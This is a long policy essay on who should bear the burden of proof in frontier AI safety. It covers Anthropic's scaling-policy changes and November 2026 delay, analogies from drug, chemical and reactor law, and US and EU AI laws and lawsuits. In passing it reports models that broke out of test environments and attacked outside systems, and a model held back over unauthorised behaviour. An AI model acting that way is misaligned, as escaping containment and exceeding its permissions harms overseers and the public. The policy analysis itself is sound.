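Anthropic had also loosened parts of its policy by amendment before 2026. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, including warning-sign tests for that level, before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped the promise in March 2025, saying that capability thresholds don't come in neat groups and that the promise added needless complexity.

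Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the policy by then contained broad thresholds for the next level but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic's main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed, but a marked-up comparison linked from the same page showed it.

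The other amendment, the weaker security requirement that Ryan Greenblatt criticised, took effect on May 14, 2025, about a week before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level was that many people might get help with weapons, which was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the model's refusals than through theft by an employee.

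That argument may be right, and a company should be able to correct a bad rule. But Anthropic's current procedure also allows it to change a rule just as the rule is about to apply. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public could learn of a looser rule on the day the company first relies on it.

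### Does a heavy burden distort the findings?

Karnofsky never expected the early policies to last. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to learn from. He advised critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revised their policies and whether they eventually resolved the open questions.

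Karnofsky's main argument in 2026 concerned honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years. The finding would have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would do the public little good because the evidence would be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

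Suppose 50 of 100 borderline models have crossed a threshold, and the company correctly reports that the other 50 have not. If admitting a crossing has no consequences for the company, it might report 45 of the 50 crossings. A report that a model is below the threshold is then wrong in 5 cases out of 55, or 9%. If admitting a crossing means a long pause, the company might report only 10. A below-threshold report is then wrong in 40 cases out of 90, or 44%, so readers learn much less from it.

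But the company stops work on ten dangerous models under the heavy burden, and may not stop work on any under the light one. More honest reports are worth that loss only if somebody acts on them, and Karnofsky himself doubted that governments or rival companies would. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have spurred others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release.

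The distortion also depends on who decides. Karnofsky's argument applies to a company that judges its own models and loses out if the answer is unwelcome. Taxpayers have a similar reason to understate their income, and governments audit them rather than abolish the tax. If an outside reviewer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, the company could keep a heavy burden of proof and the finding would be less likely to be distorted. The company would still have a reason to withhold unfavourable evidence, so the reviewer would need good access to it.

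Two episodes offer some evidence on whether the lighter burden has made Anthropic more candid. This year it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change that carried no automatic penalty. In the autumn, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic had not said so. A finding that they had could still trigger a delay or a compulsory outside review. Both episodes fit Karnofsky's view that companies speak more freely when the consequences are lighter. The second also suggests that he didn't remove all of the pressure against candor.

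He also argued that a promise needs an achievable target to be useful. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were hard to build but possible, and the policy got many teams to cooperate on them. He thought security that could withstand attacks by states was not possible within a couple of years unless the company more or less stopped. Without an achievable target, the choice was between long-shot projects and ordinary incremental improvements, and the policy no longer made the work urgent. This is a good reason to set achievable goals for staff, but a weaker reason to drop the limit on what the company may do if it misses them.

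In an interview that thezvi quotes, Chris Painter of METR also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### The charge of broken promises

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. But he argued that the company had still broken promises people had relied on, which would make it harder for anyone to trust or coordinate with Anthropic in future. He thought readers should call what remained statements of intent rather than commitments.

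Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the dispute is partly about what its staff had told people. Oliver Habryka, one of the policy's sceptics in 2023, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound them "to a mast". They had also told him that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. He cited Evan Hubinger's 2023 reply to a critic, in which Hubinger insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger maintains that he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

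Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded much of the charge. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, staff and parts of the original text had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He exempted Karnofsky, who he thought had been consistent from the start.

Habryka called Anthropic's old rule obviously unworkable. He thought the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for having made the promise. On this view, outsiders have reason to trust a company's next commitment less, even if dropping the last one was the best decision at the time.

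The discount affects the 2023 political argument about whether voluntary policies do more good than harm. In the earlier example, voluntary policies that cut the risk by 10% did net good unless they lowered a strict law's chance of passing from 40% to below 25%. If there is only an even chance that a company keeps its policy once it starts to hurt the company, the policy cuts the risk by 5% on average, and the law's chance has to stay above 33% for the policy to do net good. If companies always drop the policy at that point, it doesn't cut the risk at all, and any fall in the law's chance does net harm.

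Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom thezvi quotes, wrote that it seemed clear Anthropic and its staff had used the promises to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to adopt strict rules. Thomas replied that the aim had been to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments worked. He considered it a partial success that a voluntary trial had exposed the flaws of precise thresholds before they were written into law.

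### Three options, and a few more

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, were at first mainly negative about version 3.0 and became more positive after studying it. They compared three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the pause commitment and actually paused when it couldn't meet the requirements. By its own account, it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research.
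- It could have kept the commitment and used the competitor clause when the time came. This would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures, such as the regular risk reports. They preferred this option because it was honest about what the company would really do.

They were less worried about losing the pause than some others were, because they had never thought it likely that Anthropic would use it.

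The objection to the second option also applies, in part, to the third. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk under the new policy, it still has to argue that its own share of the danger is small, analyse its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, describe its efforts to get governments to act, and win approval from the board and the trust. These checks are useful, but they apply only if Anthropic first determines that the risk across the industry is high, so the company can avoid them by finding that it isn't.

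The list also leaves out milder changes to the old rule. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and let an independent body decide whether a rival's conduct justified an exception. That would have dealt with the self-serving argument about marginal risk without requiring the company to fall behind a reckless competitor. Williams and Freund themselves suggest smaller commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of ability.

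### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next frontier model, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

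According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that neither a safety incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens already transferred, and building restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

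The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when investors had good reason to want the next model soon. It is evidence against the prediction that a company free to continue will always continue. In April, thezvi had expected Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to go ahead in almost every case, but promised to admit the error if it ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Readers may disagree about whether six weeks counts as an extended period.

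The delay is weaker evidence about the written policy. Anthropic hadn't announced that either trigger in its appendix had been met, and Amodei didn't present the delay as a duty. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when nothing requires it to. On Habryka's prediction market, the probability that Anthropic would pause for at least a month was 35% at one point in 2023 and close to zero by April 2026. The November delay is longer than a month, but it isn't the forced pause that Hubinger had thought the commitments might bring about.

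The delay supports Karnofsky, who expects companies with committed staff to take sensible precautions if their policies leave them room. It gives little support to those who defended scaling policies in 2023 by arguing that they would make developers show that each risky step was safe before taking it. The policy does not require Anthropic to show anything before pretraining begins in January, so the delay could end on schedule with the safety work unfinished.

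The 14-day wait is similar. It gives staff time to study a new model before that model helps build the next one. But unless Anthropic also requires a finding that the model is safe, the model can start that work on the fifteenth day if nobody has found a problem, so the burden of proof falls on whoever is worried.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Companies keep their training schedules secret, and a run can slip because chips arrive late or a research idea needs more work. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would accept a real loss for safety. Suppose also that a company willing to accept one would announce a delay like this 60% of the time, and an unwilling company would do so 30% of the time, when it had little to lose from the delay. The announcement should then raise your estimate from 50% to 67%, which still leaves plenty of doubt.

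If the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic have access to training plans and computing schedules, they could say whether the next model was ready to train in November and what the safety teams finished before January.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In that case, the public knew which model was being held back and roughly why, as OpenAI had to weigh the model's unauthorised behaviour against its abilities. Anthropic's delay was not based on a comparable finding, which makes it more precautionary but also harder to check.

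In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also made a broader promise. He called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the "pause if unsafe" commitment in its simplest form, under which Anthropic continues unless its leaders become convinced of the danger, even if they are unsure.

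### An exit that keeps the burden on the company

Anthropic dropped the pause largely because an open-ended one could make it lose its place at the frontier. The November delay suggests that it can tolerate a short one. A drafter could therefore have a developer that can't make the required showing wait for a fixed period, say eight weeks. After that, it could go ahead without the showing only if an outside reviewer confirms that a rival is close to the same ability with weaker safeguards. The developer would also have to announce publicly, before going ahead, that it is relying on this exception. If the reviewer can't tell, the developer would keep waiting.

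That last condition would be the hardest for a company to accept, since its rivals have good reason to hide their progress. A company might agree to it only if the total wait were capped, for example at six months. The cap would weaken the rule, but even a capped pause puts more of the burden on the developer than a promise that applies only when there is clear evidence of a lead.

The policy would also need a rule for amendments, or the company could delete the clause. Changes that loosen a requirement could take effect 90 days after publication and not apply to any model already in training. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't loosen a requirement in the week before a release.

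## Putting the burden into law

A company can rewrite a burden of proof it set for itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it can't change one set by a legislature. Lawmakers set burdens of proof for drugs, chemicals and nuclear reactors long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. They found that much depends on procedural details, such as what happens when a regulator misses a deadline.

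### Drugs, chemicals and reactors

Since 1938, American companies have had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Under the original law, however, a company could start selling 60 days after it applied unless the agency objected, even if no one there had reviewed the application.

In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. By the time Merrell withdrew it in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress changed the default that year. The FDA must now approve a drug before anyone may sell it, so a late decision keeps the drug off the market. It must refuse approval if the tests fail to show that the drug is safe, even if they don't show that it is dangerous.

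The rule for human trials is looser. A company may begin 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA orders a hold. Lawmakers could make the same distinction for AI by setting a stricter default for release than for gathering evidence, though a training run can itself be dangerous in a way that a small drug trial is not.

The law on chemicals put the burden of proof on the regulator instead. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, about 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only by showing that it posed an unreasonable risk, and had to choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years on a ban on asbestos, which causes cancer, but a federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA also needed some evidence of risk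 before it could order a company to run tests, so it was hard to learn about chemicals that nobody had studied.

A company with a new chemical only had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2005 that about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. Companies had little reason to run a test that could only count against them, just as an "if" rule in a scaling policy gives a developer little reason to improve its evaluations.

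In 2016 Congress reversed the default for new chemicals. The EPA must now make a finding before production starts, and if it has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must restrict the chemical. If the agency misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait, so delay costs the agency money without shifting the burden of proof. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still has to show an unreasonable risk, though it can now order tests more easily and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy.

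The European Union's REACH regulation of 2006 is known for the principle "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards. This is mostly a burden of production. At registration, the European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete but does not assess the quality of the data. To restrict a registered substance, the authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk. A company has to prove its case only for a list of the most worrying substances, by showing either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

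Reactor law is the strictest. An applicant for an American operating licence carries the burden of proof, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant won't endanger the public. Risk figures inform that finding but don't replace it. One such figure is the commission's 1986 goal that a nearby reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of sudden death from all other accidents.

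| Law | If the regulator does nothing | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. drugs, 1938 to 1962 | Sale begins after 60 days | The regulator can refuse, if it acts in time |
| U.S. drugs since 1962 | No sale | No sale |
| U.S. chemicals already in use | Sale continues | Sale continues |
| New U.S. chemicals since 2016 | Production waits | The regulator must restrict the chemical |
| EU chemicals, ordinary registration | Sale begins once the file is complete | Sale continues |
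| U.S. reactors | No operation | No licence |

British law splits the burden of proof in a way that a drafter of AI safety law could copy. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a prosecutor has to show that an employer exposed people to a risk. The employer, which holds the records of its precautions, then has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

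SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, started out close to the reactor model. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. In a spring 2024 version, a developer could avoid most of the duties only if it could reasonably exclude, with a margin for safety, the possibility that its model had a hazardous ability. Otherwise it had to provide reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. A developer that didn't know whether its model was dangerous could not have met either standard.

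In August 2024, after objections from developers, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The original wording required developers to be able to give that assurance. Under reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, whoever sues has to prove that the developer fell short. A developer that tested carefully, got inconclusive results and released the model anyway might well have met the new standard. Wiener also dropped a proposed state agency and limited the heaviest fines mainly to breaches that had caused harm or an imminent threat.

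Even the softened bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on better evidence of what models can do.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides on release, but the law leaves the thresholds and the decisions to the company. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent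 danger.

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still decides what to promise. The state can enforce whichever rule the company's framework contains, so under an "if" rule the developer still gets the benefit of the doubt. The company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law therefore makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so violating that policy doesn't automatically violate the law. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban could cover some claims a company makes outside its compliance framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a leading developer would lose from a week's delay.

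SB 53 explicitly places the burden of proof on developers in one situation. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. California's lawmakers therefore knew how to assign the burden explicitly, and they did so to protect people who might supply evidence of danger.

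### New York and the European Union

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 1047, banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban never took effect either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended law dropped the ban and adopted most of California's approach. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

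The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider can contest this classification, but the presumption stands unless its arguments convince the European Commission. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

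The act doesn't specify how small the remaining risk has to be. The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills the gap. Developers that sign it commit to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Under this "unless" rule, a signatory that can't decide has to wait. Anthropic signed the code, but its own policy lets it carry on until it determines that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold.

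Each signatory still sets and applies its own criteria for "acceptable" risk, though the code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to request that they restrict or recall a model.

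| Law | Default | Standard | Judge | Penalty | Effect on a voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Release, unless the risk is unreasonable | Reasonable care | The developer, then a court | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | Would have added a legal limit to the company's own |
| SB 53 (California) | Whatever the company's framework sets | The company's own | The company; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | Makes the published framework binding |
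| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Whatever the company's framework sets | The company's own | The company; the state can sue | Up to $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Makes the published framework binding |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Wait until the developer finds the risk acceptable | The company's criteria, with a safety margin | The company, under the Commission's supervision | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Sets the default; the company fills in the criteria |

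In the 2023 debate, Wasil feared that governments would copy the companies' weak rules, while Hubinger hoped that they would build stronger rules on top of them. The two American laws look more like what Wasil feared. The European code lends some support to Hubinger's view because it adopted the companies' thresholds but changed the default.

### The case for burdening those who want restrictions

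Many people think developers should get the benefit of the doubt. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with problems if they appear. A rule written around the worst case also stops experiments whose benefits nobody can yet describe, and a developer can hardly prove the safety of something it is not allowed to try.

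Thierer accepts stricter rules for harms that are immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. People who worry about AI say AI belongs in this exception, so they disagree with Thierer less about the principle than about who has to show that the exception applies. Dealing with harm after it happens also works only if the company can pay for it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's filing to sell shares, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent against damage on that scale.

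In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and find none reliable. Insurers count past cases, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity. Physicists can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

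Risk estimates vary enough to change the decision. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. Under the rule p < B/(B + H), these estimates lead to opposite decisions whenever the harm is between about 32 and 262 times the gain.

If the harm is thousands of times the gain, both groups would advise waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a large enough harm then lets almost any invented probability justify a ban. That is a strong objection to setting policy by multiplying a guess by an enormous loss, but it doesn't establish that work should continue, because the evidence that the risk is negligible is equally poor. Their default comes from the principle about freedom, but the people exposed to the risk have a claim too, since someone who lives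 near a laboratory can reasonably reject the belief that its work is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour measures that help whichever estimate is right, such as transparency, research on the risks and stronger defences against attack. SB 53 fits that advice fairly well. Their argument is stronger against a ban based on a probability of extinction than against rules based on things people can observe, such as a model's performance on a task or the time its makers have had to study it.

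### What false alarms cost

A strict burden of proof also holds back harmless models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, regulators who hold back only the models that set off the test delay 45 harmless ones and miss 30 dangerous ones. If they instead require the developer to show that the chance of danger is below 1%, which that test can't do, they hold back all 1,000. This stops the other 30 dangerous models but delays 855 more harmless ones, so it is worth doing only if one dangerous release does more harm than about 28 delays.

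Drug regulation shows that putting the burden of proof on developers can do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell from about 40 before the 1962 law to about 16 afterwards. He concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later found that the number of drugs discovered per dollar of research had also fallen in Britain, though less steeply, so the law probably explains only part of the decline. Regulators feel more pressure to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid delaying a good one, because people harmed by an approved drug may sue and appear in the news, while people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know that they were.

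The right standard also depends on what people lose by waiting. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, they calculated that the best threshold was between about 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer it was below 2%. A single strict standard for every AI model would also ignore what people lose by waiting. Delaying a model that finds flaws in software, for example, would postpone its defensive uses.

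Advocates of restriction can limit these drawbacks without dropping the burden of proof. A rule can apply only to the few companies at the frontier, and it can delay a model instead of banning it. A delay of a few months does much less harm than losing the model permanently, unless a rival's dangerous model arrives in the meantime and the delayed one would have helped people defend against it.

### Amodei's five principles

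In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei also outlined a federal law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement, and control over how fast the frontier advances. Companies would have to assess a model before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing for legislation because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk.

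The proposed power to stop work matters most for the burden of proof. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block releases, training runs and internal use "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public", under a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary decisions. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a power to block or deter only the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

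A power to block is still weaker than a requirement for approval. If the agency has to find an unacceptable risk before it can act, it loses when the evidence is unclear, much as the FDA before 1962 could lose by running out of time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an account of the June proposals, Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. But an aircraft maker has to show that its design meets the safety rules before it gets a certificate, so a law that copied aviation would make the developer wait for approval.

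Amodei's fifth principle comes closer to this. As HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises it, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and safety requirements, and could block models that exceed the thresholds without the required protections, "not only models presenting an imminent risk". The agency would have to prove only that a model was over the threshold and lacked the protections, not that a disaster was coming. The summary leaves open which side loses if it is unclear whether a model is over the threshold. Congress could settle that by presuming that every new frontier model is over it until the developer shows otherwise, as the EU does with its compute threshold.

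The speed limit would apply automatically. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The agency could lengthen the wait. Nobody would have to prove that a threshold had been crossed for the wait to begin, though someone would still have to decide whether a model was significantly more capable. But as with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the developer could proceed when the wait ended unless the agency acted. To put the burden on the developer, the law would have to extend the wait until the agency had accepted a report on the model.

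Deadlines for evaluators can undo a strict law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework that required a federal evaluation before release but gave the evaluator no power to block the release, and let developers go ahead if the evaluation was late. How much the framework restrained developers would then depend on how many staff the agency had. The institute suggested that with only about five frontier companies, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors.

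That suggestion would also help with a complaint about Amodei's plan. HotAir's hostile commentary argues that the organisations able to audit frontier companies have close ties to Anthropic, so mandatory audits would put Anthropic's associates in charge of its rivals. Amodei's outline allows both government and licensed private evaluators, and a law could require government ones. HotAir also objects that draft legislation Anthropic circulated sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. The June framework combined that threshold with a company-size test, such as $500 million in AI revenue, which would exempt small companies if the final bill kept it.

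Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A federal law that overrode the states could prevent them from strengthening a weak burden of proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a floor and that companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. The injured person still has to prove that failure.

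Democrats take control of Congress in January. One political scientist told Stanton that they would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto what they passed, so the wording of any bill may depend on what can win enough votes to override a veto.

### OpenAI's tiers and a proposed ban

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to UA.News, the proposal sets out capability tiers, and a company must prove that it has protected itself against a tier's risks before moving up to it. As described, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the proposal does not specify who would judge the proof or any penalty for a company that moves up without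 it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a week earlier how to define the limits. According to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, developers would commit not to pass a threshold based partly on perplexity until people's ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

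Such a limit would work as a preset trigger, like the tests in Anthropic's first policy. Pachocki didn't give the first limit or a date, and he acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A company could also keep its model's perplexity just above the limit while improving the model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

OpenAI already does some of this. In September Altman said the company writes safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding it for good results, when it expects the runs to raise a model's abilities substantially. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he thought the older scaling policies focused too much on releasing finished models. A safety case written before training comes early enough to stop the run, as the critics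 from the University of York wanted, but OpenAI judges its own safety cases.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. No evidence of safety would be enough to lift that ban, whereas a heavy burden of proof stops the work only until somebody meets it.

### Asking a court to stop the companies

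Without a statute, people who want to stop AI companies can sue, but they must carry the burden of proof. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

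In an ordinary California civil case, the plaintiff must prove each essential fact to be more likely than not. The complaint cites models that broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, and quotes the executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". A 25% chance of catastrophe doesn't meet that standard, but the plaintiffs may only need to prove that the companies are creating an unreasonable danger now. A defendant's public estimate of that danger is useful evidence, even if it is as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

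In much of the rest of the complaint, the plaintiffs argue that the companies don't understand their models well enough to protect the public. That would be a strong argument before the FDA, where an applicant who can't show that a product is safe loses. In court, the companies can answer that not understanding a model doesn't prove that it's dangerous. The plaintiffs also have to show that they have suffered a loss themselves, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats.

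Plaintiffs may have an easier time if they ask for a temporary order before trial. California judges consider both how likely the plaintiffs are to win and the harm to each side in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This resembles the rule p < B/(B + H), because a grave enough harm lowers the probability that a plaintiff has to show. The companies would point to the cost of stopping, which is enormous for them and their customers.

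Some governments have asked for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

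The states would have to prove their case to get such an order. Once they had it, OpenAI would have to show alignment before building a self-improving model, and wait if the evidence was unclear. Neither California's nor New York's AI safety law requires this of developers.
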